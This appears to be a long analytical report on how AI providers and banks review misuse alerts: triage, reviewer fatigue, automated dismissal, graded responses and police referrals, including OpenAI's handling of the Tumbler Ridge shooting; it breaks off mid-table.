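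Nobody knows how much laundering the caps allowed, because a suspicious activity report is not proof of a crime. Cardholders don't complain about missed laundering, so the tests were the bank's best evidence of it.

An AI company is in the same position but would learn much less from such tests. U.S. Bank needed only 47 alerts to see that its threshold was too high. The invented provider would have to read 22,500 accounts just below its threshold for a 95% chance of finding at least one misuser, so finding nothing in a small test would be very weak evidence that it had enough reviewers.

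### Review capacity at AI companies

Outsiders know much less about staffing at AI companies. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, published by the Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

A small team could not read this many messages. Even at ten seconds each, a million messages would take 69 people a full working week. Software must therefore choose nearly all the messages reviewers see, and the delay before review depends on how many it passes on.

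OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others go to "a small team" that knows the company's usage policies and can ban accounts. In April 2026 OpenAI explained that reviewers may find a violation, send a case for more detailed review, or dismiss it or give it a lower priority because the risk seems low. Any such system needs a way to set aside low-risk cases, but a backlog is most likely to build up among the low-priority ones, because they wait whenever the team is busy.

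Neither description is enough to judge the claim that reviewers read some chats too late. Outsiders would need to know the number of alerts each day, the number of reviewers and the time from alert to decision. The EU's Digital Services Act may provide some of this, because it requires online services to publish regular reports on their automated tools and human moderators, as OpenAI noted in the letter accompanying its 2025 report.

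OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US national centre for missing and exploited children between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. Spending 20 minutes on each would occupy about 40 full-time staff. The true number of staff may be far lower, because software can recognise known images without anyone looking at them. Referrals to the police are much rarer, at more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 16 a week, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Neither figure shows how many cases are still waiting for review.

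Far more people read ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models than to investigate misuse. Cox reported on this work in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), and Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, put the number of readers in the hundreds. These contractors don't review flagged chats, so they don't add to the company's capacity to investigate misuse. They show that OpenAI can hire many reviewers when it wants to, but investigating a dangerous user takes different training from rating a model's answers.

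A company can also keep its alert queue short by not looking for some problems. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reported that OpenAI's investigators were at one time looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. People in distress are not misusing the model, but a company can miss misuse in the same way. If a provider has no classifier for a new type of scam, the scam will produce no alerts, and the team will seem to have enough staff.

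Some of the reviewing is moving to business customers, such as the regulated firms that will receive Anthropic's alerts on their own logs. Twenty firms with one part-time reviewer each may together have more review hours than a central team, but a reviewer who sees only one firm's alerts is less likely to recognise a campaign that targets several firms.

### Putting the worst harm first

When a team can't review every alert, it is better to rank them by the probability of misuse times the harm it would do, divided by the time needed for review. Ranking by probability alone would fill the day with the misuse that is easiest to recognise, which is often the least serious. The figures below are invented.

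| Alert | Probability of misuse | Harm if it goes ahead | Review time | Expected harm per minute of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam | 60% | $500 | 10 minutes | $30 |
| Romance scam | 20% | $20,000 | 20 minutes | $200 |
| Break-in at a company | 2% | $1 million | 40 minutes | $500 |
| Work on a dangerous virus | 0.001% | $1 billion | 60 minutes | $167 |

The spam alert has the highest probability but should be reviewed last. The order of the others depends heavily on the estimates of harm. If the virus could do $10 billion of damage instead of $1 billion, its alert would move from third place to first, and no one knows which figure is right.

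The provider could avoid this by giving each kind of harm its own queue and reviewers. It might assign two of its ten reviewers to biological weapons, regardless of how the alerts rank, and accept that the other eight will catch fewer scammers. This split still depends on a judgment about how much each harm matters, but managers can state and defend it more easily than a guess about how much damage a pandemic would do.

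Fraud data suggest that counting cases and counting harm can give very different results. Among the payments that Deng's software approved automatically in the Brussels data, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the payments. In the cryptocurrency data, fraud's share of the money was less than a twentieth of its share of the transactions. A team that ranked only by the chance of fraud would therefore underestimate its losses in the first case and overestimate them in the second.

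Timing also matters because a review can prevent only harm that hasn't happened yet. If a break-in is under way, the victim may lose a database if the review is delayed by an hour. If a scammer stopped using the model last month, a review is less urgent, but it can still provide a label and help investigators find linked accounts.

Misusers can also exploit the ranking. If small scams never reach the top of the queue, a careful scammer can keep each one small, much as a depositor can keep each deposit under the $10,000 reporting limit. Reviewing a few randomly chosen low-ranked alerts each week would give every offender some chance of being caught.

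### Sending each case to the best judge

Reviewers' time is also wasted on cases that software would judge better, or that nobody can judge from the evidence available. Learning to defer means training a system to decide which cases it should handle and which it should pass to a person. If the model would misjudge case x with probability e_M(x), and the reviewer would misjudge it with probability e_H(x), the gain from passing it on is

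gain(x) = e_M(x) − e_H(x)

If the team has time for k cases, it should read the k with the largest gains. A simpler rule is to send the team the cases that are hardest for the model, but this can select different cases, as these invented error rates show.

| Case | Model | General reviewer | Specialist | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam template | 2% | 5% | 5% | The model |
| Political post, with no sign of who wants it | 45% | 45% | 45% | No one has an advantage |
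| Security test that the user says a client has approved | 30% | 10% | 8% | Either person |
| Question about a toxin | 25% | 35% | 10% | The specialist |

The model is least certain about the political post, but a reviewer who sees only the same text can't judge it any better. The toxin question is worth a specialist's time, and sending it to a general reviewer would make things worse. Reviewers could resolve the security test by asking the user for proof that the client agreed to it, which the model may not be able to do.

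The method requires good estimates of how often each reviewer is wrong about each kind of case. These are hard for an AI company to get because it usually uses its investigators' verdicts as the labels. Measured against those labels, e_H(x) is zero for every case, so the system would learn to pass on as many cases as it could. If two reviewers judged the same cases separately, the company could see how often they disagree, but it would miss errors that come from a shared mistaken idea of what scammers write. Reviewers also make more mistakes when tired, so an error rate from a quiet week may not hold in a busy one.

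Deng mentions learning to defer as one way to divide work between people and software. Even if the model seemed the better judge of a case, Deng would leave it with people unless recent audits supported the model's decisions on cases with similar scores.

### Letting software clear alerts

Automated triage goes further by having software dismiss some alerts, or gather evidence on the rest so that people can decide faster. The second check at the invented provider is a simple form of it, as are the AI agents that discard false positives for OpenAI's investigators. When 99% of a search's results were false, finding five real cases meant reading about 500 results, or about 167 hours of work at 20 minutes each. The agents save nearly all that time, but the time saved doesn't show how many real cases they discarded.

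Deng's August 2026 study measured this trade-off on past payments whose true outcomes were known. The online-payment data had 3,267 payments on the first test day. The software approved the 2,777 with the lowest scores and left the other 490 for reviewers. Reviewers would also have audited 308 of the approved payments, chosen at random, bringing the total they checked to 798, or 24% of the day's payments.

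The software was allowed to approve these payments because of earlier audits. Of 6,643 audited payments in the same range of scores, 85 (1.3%) had been fraudulent. Allowing for chance, Deng put the upper limit for the true rate at 1.9%, just below the 2% that the policy permitted. Of the 2,777 payments the software approved, 41 (1.5%) were fraudulent.

The evidence was strong enough to let the software block payments automatically in the cryptocurrency data, but not in either set of card data. For an AI company, this would correspond to software that is allowed to close alerts but not accounts.

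How much work the software saved depended on several choices:

- **The permitted error.** When Deng tightened the limit on fraud among approved payments from 2% to 0.1%, the share of online payments that the software could handle fell from 84% to zero.
- **The quality of the scores.** Replacing the main model with a simpler one cut that share to 36%.
- **The speed of change.** If the team assumed that fraud among approved payments could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, the software could handle 71%. At 0.05 points a day, it could handle only 5%.
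- **The number of audits.** With audits of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of payments, people had to check 27%, 23%, 30% and 38% of them, so auditing one payment in ten left them the least work.

The assumed speed of change matters most for AI misuse, where a banned group can return within days using different methods. Under this approach, a provider that assumed such rapid change could justify dismissing very few alerts automatically. Assuming no change would let it dismiss many more, but its evidence would cover only last month's misusers.

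Deng's way of setting the limit also needs changing before an AI company could use it. Only 90 of the provider's 10,090 alerts (0.9%) point to real misusers, so a rule that allows 2% of dismissed cases to be wrong would let the software dismiss every alert. The provider should instead limit the share of true cases that the software may wrongly dismiss. With a 5% limit, the software could wrongly dismiss at most four of the 90.

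Checking that limit takes a lot of work. The second check with separate mistakes dismisses about 9,900 alerts a week, nine of them true. Two reviewers would have to work full-time, reading about 250 dismissed alerts every week, to have a 95% chance of finding even one of its mistakes in a quarter. They would spend more time checking the software than reading the 181 alerts it passed on. An audit that found only one or two mistakes would be too small to show whether the software was losing 5% of true cases or 20%.

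A provider may be tempted to skip that work and adjust the software until it produces only as many alerts as the team can handle. U.S. Bank did this when it picked score thresholds that kept its alerts at about 500 a month. The bank called its method of choosing which wire alerts to investigate "triage," and it had no written procedure for this until its regulator asked in 2014.

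## Alert fatigue and errors in human review

Even a team with time to read every alert will misjudge some of them. People who review mostly false alarms tend to miss more of the real cases, a problem usually called alert fatigue. The term covers three effects with different causes. Reviewers' attention declines when they find nothing, they may learn to distrust an alarm that is usually wrong, and they may rely too heavily on the machine's score and stop weighing the evidence.

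Most of the research comes from baggage screening, medicine and computer security. Few studies look at working fraud analysts, and the most relevant ones involve a company that sells fraud-detection software.

### Rare targets

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated X-rayed luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool and 30% when one in a hundred did.

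People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that some misses in easy searches are hasty button presses, which people correct if they get the chance. In harder searches, neither a chance to correct the answer nor a forced delay solves the problem.

Experts also miss more cases when those cases are rare. In a study described in *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that specialists missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common.

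People are also more likely to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Boredom may explain much of this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a letter T. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. The statistical models that best predicted misses included mind wandering but not the rarity of the target. But the researchers concluded that rarity probably has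 some effect of its own, since the models differed only slightly and earlier evidence for it is strong.

If chat reviewers missed cases at the rates Wolfe's volunteers did, fewer false alarms would improve their judgement as well as save them time. After the invented provider's first check, 0.9% of alerts are true, and reviewers with time to read them all would miss 30% of the 90 real cases and find 63. A second check whose mistakes are independent of the first's would leave 81 real cases but raise the share of true alerts to 45%. Reviewers would then miss about 7% of those cases and find 75. These figures illustrate only the direction of the effect, because misuse in a conversation is much harder to recognise than a letter or a tool.

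### Alarms that people stop believing

In 2013, thieves broke into the network of the American retailer Target and stole customers' card data. A new $1.6 million security tool detected the thieves' software, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did not act on it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) suggests that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm. Target's staff had also switched off the tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically.

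Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Fourteen said their tools often raised false alarms. The researchers then interviewed 21 people from seven centres. One lead analyst estimated that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives, adding "but we still have to look at them". The researchers concluded that most of these false positives were what another interviewee called benign triggers, where the software correctly finds what it was looking for but there is an innocent explanation. For example, one customer sells a product called a "drop table", apparently a piece of furniture. Those words are also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale sets off an alarm for a database attack.

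Analysts said they lost respect for alarms that came without an explanation. Some centres also judge staff by the number of cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Other analysts, who worked for outside customers, reported the opposite pressure and passed on too many alarms for fear of missing a real one. The researchers interviewed analysts recruited through managers, mostly in Britain, so their study shows what analysts think of their alarms, but not how many attacks they miss.

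Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of one security operations centre (SOC) real alarms from their workplace. The employees' verdicts were correct 83% of the time, but they could hardly ever justify them correctly.

Hospital software warns doctors about allergies, wrong doses and dangerous combinations of drugs, and doctors can override the warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Experts who checked the overrides judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. Overriding a false alarm is the right decision, but according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*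 (2026), overriding can become a habit, and clinicians then overlook the alerts that could prevent harm.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied why clinicians ignore alerts, using records of 112 primary-care doctors and nurse practitioners. These clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Acceptance was unrelated to the number of patients a clinician saw, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The study can't prove that the extra reminders caused the refusals, but it suggests that cutting repeated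 alerts would help more than cutting caseloads.

### Fraud analysts and the machine's score

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three professional fraud analysts on real online payments with scores in the uncertain middle range, which would normally go to a person for review. The researchers, most of them at the fraud-software company Feedzai, first showed the analysts only the payment details, then added the model's score, and finally added an explanation listing the six facts that had moved the score most.

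Half of the payments in that test were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai, repeated the test with the same analysts, new payments and the true fraud rate of 15%. The researchers also let analysts pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They added explanations built from random or irrelevant facts to see whether the content of the explanations mattered.

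| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Frauds caught, 2021 | Seconds per payment, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Seconds per payment, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62% | 36% | 60 | 77% | 49% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51% | 25% | 45 | 82% | 49% | 51 |
| Details, score and explanation (three methods) | 57–60% | 26–31% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 38–41% | 58–67 |
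| Details, score and random explanation | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 83% | 39% | 56 |
| Details, score and irrelevant explanation | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 81% | 30% | 62 |

In the first experiment, the score saved time but reduced the analysts' decisions to little better than guessing. In the second, it saved time and raised accuracy because the analysts declined fewer honest payments, but it did not help them catch more fraud. Even the higher accuracy is modest, since approving every payment would have been 85% accurate.

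The second experiment is better evidence of over-reliance. With the score, analysts were sure of their decisions 24% of the time, compared with 12% without it, and passed on 2.2% of cases instead of 5.9%, but they still missed half the fraud. The real explanations made them even surer, but slowed them down and did not significantly improve their decisions. They did about as well with random explanations.

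These results come from three people who went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the changes. The results also concern payments that were hard for the model to classify, where its score was least informative. An AI company's investigators would probably see more cases with high scores, where agreeing with the model is usually right.

### How each effect corrupts labels

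Each of the three effects leaves a different kind of error in the labels that reviewers produce.

When reviewers' attention lapses, they label real misuse as innocent use. If they miss 30% of the provider's 90 true alerts, it loses 27 of its scarce examples of misuse. The losses are heaviest for the rarest kinds of misuse.

Reviewers' errors concentrate on the rules they distrust. Suppose a rule raises 100 alerts a month, ten of them true, and reviewers who distrust it dismiss six of the ten. The records will show a precision of 4% instead of 10%. A manager who retires any rule with a recorded precision below 5% will then switch off a useful rule, and the records will appear to justify the decision.

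When reviewers rely too heavily on a monitor's scores, the monitor looks more accurate than it is. If 50 of 100 high-scoring accounts are innocent and reviewers wrongly confirm 20 of them along with the 50 real cases, measured precision is 70% instead of 50%. These errors are hard to spot because the labels seem to be independent human judgements.

Even a reviewer's correct verdicts can make the monitor less accurate. A security tester's request for attack code may be identical to a criminal's. If the reviewer records it as innocent, training the monitor on that verdict teaches it to treat such requests as harmless. A company could avoid this by adding a third verdict for alerts that correctly identified risky content but had an innocent explanation.

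### Reading chats instead of X-rays

No published study measures how often reviewers of AI conversations miss misuse, so the laboratory findings apply only by analogy. Chat review is probably harder in some ways. A conversation about poisoning someone may be a plan, a thriller or a joke, whereas participants in the laboratory only had to decide whether a T was in the picture. The deciding evidence may also come 80 messages in, long after a reviewer who expects fiction has stopped reading carefully.

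Ambiguous cases can also lead to the opposite error, false alarms. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple ones blue. In another experiment, people judged more research proposals unethical once truly unethical ones became scarce. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts this with searches for rare objects, in which people usually miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. Chat reviewers might therefore miss real plots and also start to treat dark humour as a threat. Regular feedback on cases with known answers would show which errors they were making.

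A reviewer who doesn't speak the user's language has to work from a translation, which may lose irony or slang. The reviewer then relies more on the machine's score, because there is little other evidence. Companies also need reviewers who know the setting, much as the analysts in Alahmadi's study needed to know a customer's business and working hours.

Reviewers who read distressing material every day, such as conversations about child abuse or suicide, may skim to protect themselves and may eventually leave. Security Magazine reported a 2022 industry survey in which 62% of respondents said alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. This is weak evidence, because the respondents handled cloud-security alerts and were giving their opinions about the cause. Still, with each departure a company would lose someone who had learned to tell fiction from real plans to cause harm.

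### Testing and supporting reviewers

One remedy is to plant test cases with known answers among the real ones. Airports do this by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn immediately when they have spotted a fake, and those whose monthly scores are too low must retrain.

Planted cases can sometimes improve detection too. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a rare T or O among similar letters and mixed in extra displays that always contained a target. When most of the extra displays contained one letter and a few contained the other, detection on the real displays rose from 68% to 76%. But when every planted target was the same letter, students got no better at finding the other one. Planting last year's scams would therefore probably not help reviewers recognise a new kind.

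Raising the apparent rate of misuse requires many planted cases. If ten reviewers see about 11 true cases among 1,200 alerts a week, the company would need to plant about 120 more for one alert in ten to be real or planted misuse, and reviewing them would occupy one person full-time. Raising the rate to one in two would nearly double the team's work. Measuring performance takes far fewer planted cases, although a reviewer who finds 14 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from 46% to 88%. The company must also keep planted cases out of the training data.

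Double review, in which two people judge each case separately, is less effective than it sounds. If each reviewer missed 30% of cases independently, both would miss only 9%. But Chen and Howe report that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double review as mixed. Chen and Howe also compared double review with a single reader who had the same workload but saw many planted cases. The single reader found more targets but raised more false alarms, and was not clearly better at telling targets from non-targets.

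A company can catch some mistaken dismissals by giving a random sample of dismissed cases to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict. It can also hide the risk score on some cases. If reviewers confirm far more misuse among similar cases when they can see a high score, they are probably deferring to it.

Rotation, meaning regular breaks or changes of task, has less direct support. Dewis and colleagues' findings suggest that a break from a long run of negatives would help. Older vigilance experiments also found that people miss rare signals, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals appeared only briefly, whereas an X-ray image stays in view. A chat also stays in view. The stronger reason for rotation is that it limits how much distressing material one person reads. But frequent moves would deprive reviewers of the specialist knowledge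 they need.

Sending reviewers fewer, better alerts is the most promising remedy because it addresses both declining attention and distrust. A provider can merge repeated alerts about one account, attach the passages that triggered each alert and retire rules that a fair audit shows to be useless. Some dangerous misuse will still be rare in the improved queue, and planted cases are most useful for keeping reviewers alert to it.

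### Does an AI reviewer get tired?

A language model doesn't get bored, and if it judges each case in a fresh session, a thousand false alarms won't affect how it judges the next one. It can read many languages and can review the worst material so that people don't have to. A company can test it in an afternoon on thousands of cases whose correct answers are known, revise its instructions, and rerun it on every stored alert.

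An AI reviewer's mistakes are likely to be more consistent than a person's. Suppose human reviewers miss 20% of misusers at random, while an AI reviewer misses only 10%, but always those who use a particular disguise. If four separate alerts concern the same misuser, people will miss all four only 0.16% of the time, while the AI will still miss 10% of misusers. Human errors are never fully random, so the real gap would be smaller, but an offender who finds a disguise that fools the AI can keep using it. An AI trained on tired reviewers' verdicts may also have learned their errors.

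Reviewers who work from an AI's summary could come to rely on it as they do on a score. Under Sumers and colleagues' method, reviewers open a random sample of prompts, which gives them a chance to notice what the summary left out.

Someone also has to check the alerts that the AI dismisses, where the rare-target effect is at its worst. An auditor who reads 250 of the invented provider's dismissed alerts a week will see a real case about once a month. That rate is under 0.1%, ten times lower than the lowest that Wolfe's volunteers faced. If the auditor misses that case, they will record that the AI made no mistakes that month.

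## Blocking, banning and reporting to the police

After a reviewer judges an alert, the provider still has to choose a response. The cost rule gives a threshold for choosing one action over doing nothing. But banks and AI companies can choose among several actions, and some hurt an innocent person far more than others, so each action needs its own threshold.

### From a refused request to a police report

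A bank that suspects a payment is fraudulent can ask the customer for more proof of identity, decline or hold the payment, close the account, or report the customer. AI companies have similar options.

| Bank | AI company | Cost of a mistake to an innocent person |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more proof of identity | Ask the user to verify their identity | A few minutes |
| Decline the payment | Refuse the request, or answer with a weaker model | An errand, or a worse answer |
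| Hold the payment | End the chat or pause the account | Hours or days without the service |
| Close the account | Ban the user | Stored work, and perhaps a livelihood |
| File a suspicious activity report | Refer the user to the police | Often nothing they notice at a bank; possibly an arrest after a referral |

The two columns differ most in the last row. A bank files its report confidentially and may keep the customer. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, refers banks to guidance on continuing a customer relationship after a report. A police referral can bring officers to someone's home the same day.

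*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes some milder steps that OpenAI added in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. These last two limits apply whatever the user intends, so they don't require a threshold for suspicion.

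To set thresholds for a series of actions, suppose that action j does A_j of damage to an innocent person and prevents a share s_j of the harm M that a misuser would cause. Moving from a milder action i to a harsher action j is worthwhile if the probability of misuse satisfies

p > (A_j − A_i) / [(A_j − A_i) + (s_j − s_i)M]

The table applies this to a scam that would cost its victims $2,000. All the figures are invented.

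| Action | Damage to an innocent user | Share of harm prevented | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | $1 | 20% | 0.25% |
| Require an identity check | $5 | 40% | 1% |
| Pause the account for a week | $50 | 60% | 10% |
| Close the account | $2,000 | 80% | 83% |

A provider that can only close an account or ignore it should close it when the probability of misuse is above 56%. The threshold rises to 83% when the provider can also pause the account, because pausing already prevents most of the harm and closing it adds little benefit but a lot of damage.

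Milder actions also produce evidence, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the provider with 10 million accounts asks every user flagged by its first check to verify their identity. If 95% of innocent users and 30% of misusers complete the verification, failing to complete it is a fairly strong sign of misuse. The provider pauses the accounts that fail and sends them to investigators, who correctly identify 90% of the misusers and mistake 1% of the innocent users for misusers.

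| Stage | Misusers | Innocent users | Share who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so asked for identification | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Failed the check, so paused | 63 | 500 | 11% |
| Confirmed by an investigator, so banned | 57 | 5 | 92% |

If the provider banned everyone its monitor flagged, it would remove 90 misusers but also close 10,000 innocent people's accounts. By escalating gradually, it removes 57 misusers and wrongly bans five people. Low precision is therefore tolerable at the first stage if the first response is mild and easy to undo. However, gradual escalation lets 33 of the flagged misusers keep their accounts, and asking for identification warns a careful offender that someone is looking.

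### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). Eleven days after the shootings, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

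OpenAI described its handling of the case in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and staff had then reviewed it. The reviewers found that the user had broken the usage policy and closed her account. But they did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's test for referring a user to the police.

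The same evidence therefore met the threshold for a ban but not for a police report. That can be reasonable, since a mistaken report does more damage than a mistaken ban. But the ban was a weak remedy, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account and OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return did not catch it. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then told the police. O'Leary did not say when Van Rootselaar opened it or what she had written on either account.

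If a provider bans someone for violent conversations but tells nobody else, the only people who know about the danger are no longer monitoring that person.

### What OpenAI changed

Before the shooting, OpenAI described its standard for a referral as "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun revising its criteria several months before her letter, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. The new criteria allow for the possibility that someone is about to attack without having discussed a target, a weapon or a date with ChatGPT. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 under these new criteria.

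O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) added that the most worrying cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. When the company bans someone, it also aims to ban their other accounts. It notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

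The wording of the standard has hardly changed and still requires an imminent and credible risk, but reviewers now accept different evidence of that risk. Outsiders can't tell from the published text how large the change is, because that depends on how many more accounts now qualify.

### Judging a threshold by one miss

The old threshold missed a killer, but that alone doesn't show it was too high. Any threshold above zero will miss someone, and a provider can always rewrite its criteria to catch a case it already knows about. Judging the threshold would also require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed in 2025 and what happened to their owners.

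Suppose a provider bans 5,000 people a year for violent conversations, and five of them will go on to attack someone. Under a strict standard, it refers 500 people to the police, including three of the five. Under a looser standard, it refers 2,500, including four of the five, so the 2,000 more referrals include only one more attacker.

If a needless police visit does $10,000 of harm in fear, lost reputation and officers' time, the extra referrals do about $20 million of harm. If an attack does $80 million of harm and a warning lets the police prevent one in four, the expected benefit is also $20 million, so the choice between the standards depends on figures that nobody has measured. Under either standard, at least one attacker gets through and makes the news, so nobody can tell from one known miss which standard the provider was using, let alone which is better.

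The missed case in Tumbler Ridge is still useful evidence of why the reviewers erred. If they expected a would-be attacker to describe a target, a weapon and a date, they were looking for details that many attackers would have no reason to give a chatbot. Correcting that mistake makes sense whatever the right number of referrals is.

A referral also helps only if the police can act on it. OpenAI's lawyers have argued that the case involves local policing, mental-health treatment and gun regulation as well as ChatGPT. They argued this to move the lawsuits to Canada, but the underlying point is sound. Nobody has shown publicly whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting.

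### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) noted that the company gave no total for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new criteria have raised the number. OpenAI also did not disclose the countries, the share of cases with a specific target, the resulting arrests, or the number of conversations the referrals came from.

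O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, which would put the referrals at roughly one user in a million or fewer. OpenAI makes more referrals to police than it receives emergency requests for user data from governments, which sent only 28 in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One concerned a farmer in Brazil whom police accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were missing, investigators could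 not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or played along with a story.

The other report was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two examples chosen by the company can show that referrals sometimes uncover something serious, but not how often.

Anthropic refers users to the police too. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) compared two cases using press reports. In one, a user told Claude on a Friday in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. He said he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested him.

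Six weeks after the first case, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company reported her. She now faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

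Brinsa, a consultant, complained that Anthropic's published policies don't explain who decides to make a report, how quickly, or against what threshold. He did not argue that the company should have kept quiet in either case. Without knowing how Anthropic makes these decisions, it is hard to interpret the four days between the threat and the report in San Francisco. They could reflect careful investigation, a weekend backlog or a judgement that the danger was not urgent.

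OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo pointed out that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or error rates. The most useful figures would be the number of flagged accounts at each stage and what the police found after each referral.

### Penalties for silence

Victims and their families are suing OpenAI for failing to report Van Rootselaar. Penalties for not reporting give companies a reason to report more, and money-laundering enforcement shows how that can backfire. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models the problem with one transfer, one bank and one government.

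The bank pays to monitor the transfer, receives a signal that is either suspicious or reassuring, and decides whether to file a report. A short report can't hold everything the bank knows about the customer, so the government learns only that the bank was suspicious. The government then decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

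Let α be the share of transfers that are laundering and δ the probability that the signal is right. By Bayes' rule, the probability of laundering after a reassuring signal is

β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ)

Let c be the bank's cost of filing a report, F the fine, and I₀ the chance that the government investigates an unreported transfer. Not reporting a transfer after a reassuring signal costs the bank β₀ × I₀ × F on average. If F exceeds c/(β₀I₀), the bank saves money by reporting even transfers it believes are honest.

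Suppose that 10% of transfers are laundering, far more than in reality, and that the signal is right 90% of the time. The signal then marks 18% of transfers as suspicious, and half of those are laundering. Among the other transfers, one in 82 is laundering. The government investigates 82% of reported transfers and 2% of unreported ones. If a report costs the bank $100, the tipping point is $100 × 82 / 0.02, or $410,000.

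| Fine | What the bank does | Transfers reported | Laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Doesn't monitor | None | 16% |
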